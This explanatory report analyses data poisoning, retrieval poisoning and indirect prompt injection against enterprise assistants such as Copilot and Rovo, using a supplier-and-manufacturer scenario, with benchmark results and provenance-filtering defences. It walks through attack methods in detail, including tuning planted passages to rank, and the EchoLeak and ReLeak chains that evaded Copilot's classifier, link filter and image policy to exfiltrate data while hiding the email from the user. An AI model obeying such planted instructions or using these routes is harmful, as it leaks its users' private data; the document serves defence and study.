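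Researchers staged all of these attacks, mostly on small models and often with secrets they had inserted themselves. For a manufacturer that uses an established developer's model, runs no unknown code and keeps the assistant internal, ordinary memorization is probably the bigger worry. *SOFT* (2025) found significant leakage after a single pass over the fine-tuning data, without any poisoning. It also found that LoRA leaks less than full fine-tuning, but LoRA isn't a reliable defense against an active attacker, because the attacks on Llama models by Al Mamun and colleagues and by Li and colleagues both succeeded with it.

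The risk is much greater if the manufacturer puts a chatbot on its website and regularly fine-tunes it on customers' conversations. Any stranger can then add text to the training data and query the fine-tuned model. Furukawa and Oprea describe a version of their attack for this situation in which the attacker writes only the requests and the company's own chatbot supplies the replies. The attacker needs a fair idea of what other customers ask about, but doesn't need a tampered model or knowledge of any particular record.

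## Poisoned documents in search and retrieval

Text planted in training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. An assistant that searches for documents can repeat a false statement within a day of publication, with no change to the model's weights. If the seal seller wants the pump manufacturer's engineers to buy its seals, it only needs to publish a page that their assistant finds and repeats as fact.

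### How a planted passage gets into the results

Retrieval ranks passages by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the question's. This score is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses three. Suppose an engineer's question about seals for hot-water pumps has the vector (3, 4, 0), and the assistant reads the two passages with the highest scores. The table includes two versions of the seller's text, but the collection would contain only one of them.

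| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to choosing pump seals | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| Seller's text with the engineer's question copied in front | (3, 7, 4) | 0.86 |
| General page on pump maintenance | (2, 1, 2) | 0.67 |
| Seller's text alone | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 |
| Staff holiday rules | (0, 0, 5) | 0 |

The guide's score is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The seller's text alone ranks below both honest pages about pumps, so the model never reads it. When the question is added in front, the text displaces the maintenance page. It only has to outscore the weakest passage that the assistant would otherwise have read.

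### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) formally sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The search must retrieve it for the target question, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. A passage that only repeats the question ranks very high but doesn't support the attacker's answer, while a convincing falsehood may rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore put the question in front of a short false account that a language model had written to support the wrong answer. The attacker needed no access to the assistant and couldn't see the other documents.

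The researchers tested the attack on three collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, with 100 target questions for each collection and five planted passages per question. An assistant using Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. On the smallest collection, passages containing only the question worked 3% of the time, and passages containing only the false account worked 69% of the time. When the researchers reworded the questions, the attack still worked 79–93% of the time.

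The test favored the attacker by having the assistant read five passages per question, the same number the attacker had planted. On the smallest collection, about 96% of what the model read was therefore false. A careful human given the same five passages might have reached the same answer. The attack worked less often when genuine passages outnumbered planted ones. With a single planted passage on the same collection, Chang and colleagues reported a success rate of 58% against the open model Llama 2 7B, compared with 97% for five.

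Even so, 58% is high for one passage among 2.7 million. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. The models tested in *PoisonedRAG* are now old, and all of its target questions had short factual answers. A question about which seal to buy has no single right answer, so a wrong answer is probably harder to notice.

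### Whether ordinary questions find the text

A search engine's ranking gives some protection against unrelated instructions, but much less against false statements on the right topic. Chang and colleagues found that ordinary questions never retrieved untuned malicious text, but the text they planted was an order to answer "yes" to everything, which had no connection with the subject of the questions. The false accounts planted in *PoisonedRAG* were about the subject, and many ranked well without tuning. On one collection, the search retrieved nearly all of them even when the question was not added to the start of the text.

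An attacker can overcome that protection by adding about ten tuned tokens to the planted text. In each round, the software that Chang and colleagues used tries 5,000 random strings, measures how close each one brings the text to the question, and uses the best fifth to guide the next batch. Thirty rounds take 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 with one of OpenAI's models. On most of the 11 collections, a single tuned document almost always reached the top five. On the two hardest, it usually did so more than 80% of the time, with about 15 tokens.

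The attack's success depended on the score of the fifth-best legitimate passage, which a planted passage has to beat to enter the top five. The size of the collection made no visible difference. In a medical collection where every attack succeeded, the fifth-best score averaged 0.64. In a large collection of web passages, it averaged 0.75 for the questions on which the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 where it failed. A company's internal index could therefore be vulnerable even with millions of files, since it may hold only one or two about a particular supplier.

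The attack has practical limits. Tokens tuned for one embedding model often fail on another; those tuned on a small Qwen model worked on OpenAI's only 10% of the time. The attacker therefore needs to know, or guess, which model the company uses. Chang and colleagues tested only vector search. Copilot combines vector and keyword search, and some systems re-rank the results with a second model. Either step might keep the planted text out.

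Retrieving a poisoned document doesn't guarantee that the assistant will repeat its answer. In a test on real company email, the search returned the planted message for every question, but an assistant built on GPT-4o gave the planted answer at most 16% of the time. It followed planted instructions to send emails far more often.

### Pages written for chatbots

Companies already pay to have chatbots find and cite their pages, a trade known as generative engine optimisation. carlmiller.co's *AI Manipulation* counts more than 50 firms in the business. Propagandists have similar plans. In June 2026 Bloomberg described 73 leaked documents from Russia's Social Design Agency, which is under American, British and EU sanctions. According to a summary of the documents by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the agency planned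 imitations of Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots, including some 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three such sites existed before a hosting company blocked them.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's pages in Common Crawl, so they may also reach training sets, but the dispute over Pravda is mostly about what chatbots find when they search.

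NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from a Moscow-based "news" network. It reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts the team wrote to match very specific Pravda stories. The team concluded that chatbots cite these sites because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have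 published little or nothing. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard maintains that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact.

Data voids and deliberate planting are compatible, though, because a propagandist can create a void by inventing a detail that nobody else has had reason to write about. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish fighter pilot whom Russia supposedly killed in Ukraine. No such pilot existed, so for a while the only pages about his death were false, and several chatbots repeated the story. If planted pages work through search, they should work best on obscure questions, which is what Alyukov and colleagues found. Their result is good evidence that most people will rarely see Pravda's claims in an answer, but it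 can't establish whether someone planted the pages for chatbots to find.

Later tests produced a wide range of figures, largely because they used different kinds of questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. The think tank Demos tested claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice.

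| Test | Questions | Answers that backed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them narrow | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Known data voids | 20% for Claude Sonnet 5, 34% for Mistral Large |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Under 10%, and lower still for ordinary news questions |

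GDI's headline figure of about 70% for both models includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. The table counts only answers that presented the claim as true. The same question can also get different answers. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a certain Ukrainian village, and the replies ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes.

The Demos figure leaves out another 31% of answers, which used the outlet's claims without naming their origin, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that Demos asked leading questions and didn't show that Russia had planted the pages for chatbots. Several of these tests used leading questions. Greene and Shapiro's study is the best guide to the general risk because it is by far the largest, with nearly 90,000 answers, and includes the kind of question people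 normally ask. GDI's figures are more relevant to questions about obscure subjects.

Blocking unreliable sites does not reliably stop an assistant from repeating their claims. When GDI gave Claude's search a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on them in the results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Claude agreed with the false or contested claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to mean much. In May 2025, NewsGuard, which sells a product for filtering such material, found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites.

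Seals for an uncommon pump are a data void too, and some of the few pages about them come from people who sell seals.

### Recommendations saved in an assistant's memory

An advertiser can also get text into an assistant's context without ranking high in search results. Many assistants have a memory, a list of saved facts and preferences that carries over into later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant recommendations there, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company's website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

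Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind among links in email traffic. They came from 31 genuine companies in fields including health, finance and law. One was a security vendor. Promoters of free software for adding the buttons advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

A saved recommendation can influence many later answers without competing with other passages each time. Suppose an engineer clicks such a button on the seal seller's blog in March. In June, the assistant could favour that seller even if its search returns no poisoned pages. The engineer's click submitted the request, so it seems to come from the engineer, and a rule to trust the user more than outside web pages wouldn't stop it.

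Microsoft gives no success rate. It says the prompts' effects varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in Copilot. The figure of 31 companies therefore counts those that tried, some of which may have achieved nothing. Users can inspect and delete saved memories. Microsoft advises security teams to search email and chat for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

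### Checking passages before answering

Many proposed defences judge each passage separately. Zou and colleagues tested two systems that do this. Self-RAG trains the model to decide when to use retrieved text and to criticise its own answers, while CRAG uses a small additional model to score how good the retrieved passages are. These systems reduced the attack's success rate from 91–99% to 73–87%. Checking relevance is a poor way to catch planted passages, because a planted passage about seals is highly relevant to a question about seals.

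Filters for odd-looking text have a similar problem. The false accounts in *PoisonedRAG* read like normal prose, so a perplexity filter strict enough to catch most of them would also reject many legitimate passages. Chang and colleagues' tuned tokens looked unusual, but repeating the malicious text lowered its perplexity below that of clean documents. Rewording each question before the search reduced retrieval of their text by less than 10 percentage points on most collections. Tuning the text against several rewordings at once removed that benefit.

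The layered defence by Ahmed and colleagues did much better against injected instructions. It screens the user's request, gives retrieved text less authority than the operator's instructions, and checks the answer before the user sees it. In tests on three models, the attack success rate fell from 71.4% to 11.3%. The checks added a median of 61.2 milliseconds per request and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless requests a day would have about 480 flagged. The system doesn't compare passages with one another, so a false statement that contains no instruction could probably get through.

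Comparing passages would address false statements more directly. An assistant could answer the question separately from each of five passages and keep the answer that most of them support. One planted passage could then change only one of the five answers, but three could decide the result. This method would need at least five model calls instead of one, and it would work badly for questions that require facts from several documents. It would also fail in a data void, where most of the passages may be planted. If the assistant retrieves the same false story from five Pravda sites, a simple vote would count them as five agreeing sources, although all five may have copied the story from a single source.

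## How a document the assistant reads can make it leak data

The seal seller can use a planted document to get the pump manufacturer's price list. The manufacturer's assistant can open files that the seller can't, and if it treats a sentence in the document as an instruction, it can fetch the list and send it out. False claims about seals can cost the manufacturer money, but they don't give the seller access to the list.

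### Instructions and data in one sequence

The earliest attacks of this kind came from users. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Perez and Ribeiro described in 2022 how a user could type instructions that made a model abandon its task or reveal its developer's hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that someone other than the user could carry out the attack. They hid text in a web page, and a chatbot that read the page overrode its own rules. This was an early demonstration of indirect prompt injection, the technique the seal seller used on the trade wiki.

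In 2023, a chatbot could do little with injected instructions except mislead its user. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, followed text hidden in a web page's code and tried to trick people into giving away personal information. Enterprise assistants can now search mail, create files and run programs, so an attacker who exploits the same weakness can do much more.

The assistant is vulnerable because instructions and retrieved text reach the model as a single stream of tokens. The software puts markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too. Training the model to prioritize the operator's instructions reduces the chance that it will obey a retrieved passage but doesn't eliminate it.

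In a similar attack on databases, called SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the contents can't change the command. This fix doesn't carry over to an assistant, because people often want it to act on instructions in a document, as when an engineer asks it to follow the steps in an attached guide.

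### What a leak requires

A planted instruction can make an assistant leak data only if the assistant has all three parts of what Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

An enterprise assistant almost by definition has access to private data and exposure to untrusted content, because it is built to search private files and an inbox that accepts mail from anyone. It is less obvious how the data could get out, since an assistant that cannot send email may seem unable to send anything.

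However, any request to a web server can carry data. A web address can include extra text after the name of the site, and the server normally records the full address of every request. If software can be made to request a picture from the seller's server, at an address that ends with the pump manufacturer's discounts, the seller can read the discounts in the server's log, even if the picture doesn't exist.

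### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security used a picture in this way against Microsoft 365 Copilot, in an attack they called EchoLeak (listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, on which Willison was commenting. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open, click or approve anything.

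Suppose the seal seller had known about the flaw in early 2025 and emailed one of the pump manufacturer's salespeople, who never opened the message. A week later, the salesperson asks Copilot what discount a customer gets. Copilot searches the mailbox and the company's files, and places both the price list and the seller's email in its context. Copilot retrieves the email for many different questions because it is long and written as a series of guides to different office topics.

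Microsoft used a classifier, a separate program, to screen text for injected instructions before the model read it. Aim's researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient. The email never mentioned an AI or Copilot, and it read like a request from one office worker to another. Ravia thinks such emails are inherently hard to detect, partly because developers have few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on.

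The email did contain one suspicious request, to put the most sensitive information in the context into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an outsider directs the model to private data unrelated to that text. A screening program could look for such requests, and Aim sells one that does. The company therefore has an interest in describing the problem this way, but the category is useful because it depends on who wrote the request and what data it asks for, not on whether the wording sounds hostile.

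The researchers first had Copilot put the address in a link. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only links written in the usual way. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text, allows other ways of writing links, and links written in those ways stayed in the answer. A user still had to click the link, so the researchers switched to an image, which a browser loads automatically.

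Another control, the Content-Security-Policy on Copilot's web page, then blocked the request. This policy lists the sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. Many Microsoft services were, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did so only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service had no such condition. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the private text in the address.

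The salesperson would probably have noticed nothing. The email also included an instruction that its "recipient" never refer to it, so Copilot didn't list the email among its sources, and the image might have looked like an ordinary broken picture.

An attacker using EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat so far and the files Copilot had fetched. This was a serious leak, but it didn't expose the whole company archive. The data the attacker got depended on what the employee had asked, and a question about holiday rules might have yielded little of value.

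Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The public disclosure followed on 11 June. Ravia writes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

Reddy and Gujral go too far when they call EchoLeak the first case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, and say that such attacks had been largely theoretical. The only known thefts were the researchers' own tests, and Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or could extract only certain data, whereas EchoLeak needed an email and an ordinary question.

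### ReLeak

Microsoft's fix closed the routes that Aim had found, but in June 2026 another security company, Varonis, described a new one. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that a single click could make Copilot leak login codes, emails and meeting details.

On 3 December 2026, Aim's former researchers, now Cato AI Labs, published three attacks that again needed no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering a normal question. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot didn't follow direct orders in an email but could be tricked into following instructions that looked like legitimate requests. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

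One attack again used an image, which the browser loaded from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The browser's policy allowed this, and Bing's servers passed the request on to the attacker. The 2025 Teams attack used nearly the same method. Tamilselvan (2026) points out in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft Through Emails* that the policy covered the loading of the image but not what Microsoft's service did afterwards. SecurityLab (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian report on the findings, that SearchLeak had used a similar channel.

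In another attack, the researchers had Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. One to eight minutes after the conversation ended, a Microsoft system requested the link, although nobody had opened the file. The researchers thought the timing and form of the requests were consistent with automated link inspection, which would mean that a routine check sent the data to the attacker.

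The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. Microsoft's documentation said that these programs run on isolated virtual machines with no network traffic in or out. The researchers' code nevertheless sent confidential data straight to an outside server, after removing the settings that directed its traffic through a controlled connection. A program can ignore or change such settings, so a reliable block has to be in the network itself, where the program can't reach it.

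Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, matches each flaw to its patch. Cato reported all three between 29 July and 20 August 2026, which gives a range for how long each fix took:

| Way out | Catalogue number | Patched in 2026 | Days from report to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | 28–50 |
| Generated files | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | 83–105 |
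| Image through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | 87–109 |

Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to SecurityLab, the code interpreter flaw has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, raised from 7.4, but no public scores could be confirmed for the other two flaws. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published.

Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The Bing attack supports them, since a second Microsoft service was still relaying requests a year after the Teams case, and it is hard to see why. The other two attacks suggest a different problem. Being able to create files and run code made Copilot more useful, but each ability also let private data leak in a new way that the older controls didn't cover.

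Strict file permissions would have helped only a little. An attacker who emailed a warehouse worker might have obtained no prices, but the salesperson needs the price list, and Copilot had no separate rule about whether text the salesperson was allowed to read could also leave the company.

### A setting that missed the channel

*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2026, describes an attack that can leak data from Rovo even when an administrator has turned off its web access to guard against such attacks. Rovo is the assistant that Atlassian provides for its Jira task tracker and Confluence document system.

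A user uploads a guide to organising tasks that they found online, without knowing that it contains hidden instructions. The user then asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches the tickets and documents, adds their contents to the address of the attacker's website and opens that address with its tool for reading web pages, without asking for approval. The user sees sensible suggestions about the tickets and no sign that anything else happened.

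Switching off Atlassian's organisation-wide "Enable web search" setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but didn't remove the tool that opened search results, and the attack needed only that tool. An administrator who reasonably relied on the setting had no indication that it was incomplete. Rovo also displayed images from its answers, which PromptArmor identified as a second way to leak data.

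PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack, although in its demonstration the victim uploads the malicious file. The label fits better for other sources it lists, such as support tickets, because a customer can write one and wait for an employee's request to bring it into the assistant's context. Jira tickets from outsiders therefore expose a company in much the same way as incoming email.

PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian replied with thanks and a case number, but PromptArmor says it heard nothing more in over two months of follow-ups, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

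### How often models obey

These cases show that an attack can work, but not how often a model that reads a planted instruction will follow it. Several companies have tried to measure that rate, and their results range from less than 1% to more than 90%.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, covers the newest models. PromptArmor started with GDPval, a collection of realistic professional tasks, and used software to add attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. For example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy using material that contains hostile instructions. The attacks aimed to steal data, run ransomware or tamper with systems, so the results don't measure leaks alone.

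Across the original 21 models, 34.9% of the attacks succeeded. The newer models from most developers did much better than the older ones:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 22.4% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2, 10.0% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, 38.6% | Muse Wonder, 15.2% |
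| xAI | Grok 4.5, 91.4% | Grok 4.7, 33.3% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 50.0% |

The models in each pair aren't always the same size or type, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with progress. A company also can't assume an upgrade is safer, because Kimi got clearly worse.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, added later, had the lowest rate at 2.4%. All the published percentages fit 210 runs per model, apparently five runs of each of 42 tasks, which would make 2.4% five successful attacks. PromptArmor gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, roughly what results from treating all 210 runs as independent. Runs of the same task probably tend to end the same way, which would make the real uncertainty larger. The order of the top few models therefore means little, but the gap between them and Grok 4.5 is far too big to be chance.

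PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and benefits from alarming figures. So do some other firms in this field, which report even higher rates. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on AgentRedBench, which has 215 scenarios across 24 business services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Without a separate guard program, the attacks succeeded 32% to 81% of the time. Cohen and Segal (2026) report in *ENT-IPI Bench* that all eight models they tested failed in most of 147 enterprise scenarios.

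Gray Swan, which organises contests in breaking AI systems, offered $40,000 in prizes for a three-week contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. They made more than 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The contest's low success rates are compatible with the benchmarks' high ones. Gray Swan counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, a stricter test than the action alone. Its total also includes every failed attempt by participants. Dingeto and Leeney, by contrast, chose cases in which it is unclear what the user has authorised. A success rate depends on the set of attacks as much as on the model, so none of these figures is the chance that an email to the pump manufacturer would work.

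### Repeated attempts

Gray Swan also found that the models kept failing at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. An attacker who can try again is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who gets a single attempt.

VentureBeat reports prompt injection results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's safety document) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

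If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 30 attempts more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, which suggests that some kinds of attack almost always failed while others succeeded easily. Knowing which tasks are most vulnerable is therefore more useful to a defender than knowing the average success rate.

Other developers gave less detail than Anthropic, at least in the spring of 2026. A comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and included results for repeated attempts in some of them. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. A buyer couldn't have compared the three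 companies from their own documents, and a score against known attacks is a weak guide to how a model will handle new ones.

The risk to a company also depends on the other steps. For one employee who receives a malicious email, it is roughly

P(leak) = P(email retrieved) × P(instructions obeyed) × P(data gets out).

Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 employees receive the email, the assistant retrieves it for one in ten of them, the model obeys its instructions one time in 20, and the assistant can always send data out. The chance of a leak is 0.5% for each employee, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. With a better model that obeys one time in 100, the chance of at least one leak falls to 39%. This calculation treats the 500 cases as independent, but they wouldn't be, because all the employees have the same assistant and similar emails. If the company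 closes every route for sending data out, the leak can't happen, however often the model obeys.

Preventing data leaks is hard. Copilot's designers had blocked outside links, restricted images and isolated the code interpreter, but researchers found ways around all of these controls.

### Why stronger models still fail

In a crude injection, the attacker tells the model to ignore its instructions and send a file to a stranger. Ordinary business documents seldom contain such commands, and developers can train a model on thousands of examples until it disregards them. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's classifier would have flagged an injection this crude.

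The harder cases look like normal work. For example, the pump manufacturer's quotation procedure might tell staff to enter the current discounts in a form on a certain website. The assistant should follow that line if the sales manager wrote it, but not if the seal seller added it. The words are identical, so a model can't tell the two cases apart by understanding the sentence better. It would need reliable information about who wrote the line.

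A more capable model may notice that the website is unfamiliar or that its task doesn't require anyone's discounts, which probably explains some of the improvement in FrontierBreach. But an attacker can choose a request that fits the task more closely, and an assistant that is suspicious of every instruction in a document will also refuse to follow the company's real procedures.

A model's capability can also help an attacker. Ravia argues that the model behind Copilot was vulnerable partly because it was so good at following complex instructions. The email had to get the model to find the most sensitive item in a mass of text, insert it in an address and write the result in an unusual notation while answering the employee's question. A weaker model might have avoided the leak only because it couldn't follow these instructions.

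### Demonstrations and real attacks

Security researchers carried out EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak and the Rovo attack and reported them to the affected companies. The benchmark figures also come from staged tests. None of this is evidence that criminals have stolen data from an enterprise assistant this way.

There is better evidence that people outside research plant text for AI systems to obey, such as the "Summarize with AI" buttons Microsoft found and the injections in Common Crawl's archive. But the companies behind the buttons wanted promotion and had no reason to look for a way to extract data.

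The lack of known victims is somewhat reassuring for EchoLeak, because Microsoft ran the servers that relayed the data and could examine their records. It is weaker evidence when only the company using the assistant can look for signs of a leak. In the Rovo attack, the conversation looked normal afterwards. In ReLeak's file attack, the request came from Microsoft's systems minutes after the chat had ended, so the pump manufacturer's own network logs probably wouldn't have shown it. A company whose price list leaked this way might find out only when a customer quoted other customers' discounts.

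Attackers may also have had little need for such methods. Specialists had to work hard to find the gaps in Copilot's controls, Microsoft closed them within months, and an ordinary fraudulent email that asks for a password takes much less effort. That difference in effort may be shrinking. According to SecurityLab, Cato's researchers found the ReLeak flaws by directing AI agents that wrote test attacks, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

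## Filtering training data by where it came from

An assistant can't tell from the wording alone who wrote an instruction, and a developer assembling a training set has the same problem with billions of pages. Provenance filtering can reject text even when its wording looks harmless, but it is only as complete and accurate as the record of where the text came from.

### From the crawl to the training set

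The record of a page's origin starts when a crawler fetches it. The crawler can note the address, the time and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the page's contents. With SHA-256, for example, changing a single letter produces a different code, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same one. Ownership is harder to record, because the registration of a web address may name a company but doesn't identify who wrote a comment on the page.

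Anyone who later copies the data recalculates each hash and throws away files that don't match. The developer then decides which sources to admit, which to reject and which to give less weight, meaning that the training software picks their pages less often. If an attacker plants n documents, the filter removes a share r of them, and the software shows each remaining one to the model w times on average, the model sees planted text about

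n × (1 − r) × w

times. A low weight for anonymous web text reduces this number. But developers often repeat sources they consider especially good, and a planted page in such a source gets the same extra exposure.

Before training, the developer can request each page again to check that it is still public. At a thousand requests a second, rechecking all 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August archive would take about 25 days, so it makes sense to recheck only the pages that pass the other filters. Rechecking also discards some harmless material. Carlini and colleagues found that about 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in a captioned collection from 2018 were still online in 2023, so a recheck then would have discarded roughly 12%. The developer should use the recheck only to delete pages, and not train on the new versions, because anyone who has bought a lapsed domain since the crawl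 could have supplied the new text.

A scanner then searches the remaining text for passwords, keys and personal details. The developer keeps a record of each document's source with the document. When a company reports a leak or a researcher discovers a poisoned site, the developer can use these records to find the affected text, leave it out of the next training set and list the models that have already trained on it. Deduplication can remove the addresses needed for this search. If 40 sites carry the same page and the developer keeps one copy with one address, a search for any of the other 39 addresses will miss it.

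This is how the steps would treat the price list and the seal seller's lines on the trade wiki:

| Step | Price list, public for one day | Seller's lines on the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Record the origin | Manufacturer's own site, on Tuesday | The wiki, plus the editor's name if the developer collects the edit history |
| Verify the copy | Matches | Matches |
| Admit by source | Admitted as a company's official site | Given a low weight, if the developer knows that anyone can edit the wiki |
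| Recheck the page | Rejected, because the page has gone | Rejected only if an editor has removed the lines |
| Scan for secrets and personal data | Probably missed | Nothing to find |
| Keep the record | The developer can remove the list after a complaint | The developer can remove the lines after a report |

### Hashes and lapsed domains

A hash check stops an attacker who buys a lapsed domain to replace the images in a published dataset, because the new images won't match the hashes the maintainer recorded before the sale.

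The check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress pictures, which changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues found that only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online in the 2018 collection matched the originals, so a strict check would have left a third of the dataset. In the larger LAION-400M, about 183 million of 408 million images had changed within a year, and a sample of a few thousand domains showed no sign of an attack. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes because it is based on how a picture looks, but an attacker can design a harmful picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

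Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older collections of face photographs came with hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection verified them. The researchers have since added an optional check to the program used for about three-quarters of the downloads they observed.

A matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. If the attacker owned the domain before then, the poisoned version will pass the check. Common Crawl has no earlier trusted copy to compare a page with, and Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". They suggest that a developer could accept a claim only if it appears on many different sites. This would exclude the price list, which appeared on one site, but also much useful specialist information. It would do little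 against the Pravda network, which has about 150 sites.

### Delayed and randomly ordered snapshots

A hash can't stop someone from editing a Wikipedia article just before the snapshot software copies it, because the software records the hash of the vandalised page. The defence against this is to make the attacker keep the edit in place for longer.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. The attacker would then have to leave an edit up for the whole snapshot period to be sure of getting it in, and editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the snapshot takes 24 hours, the share of articles protected is roughly

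1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%.

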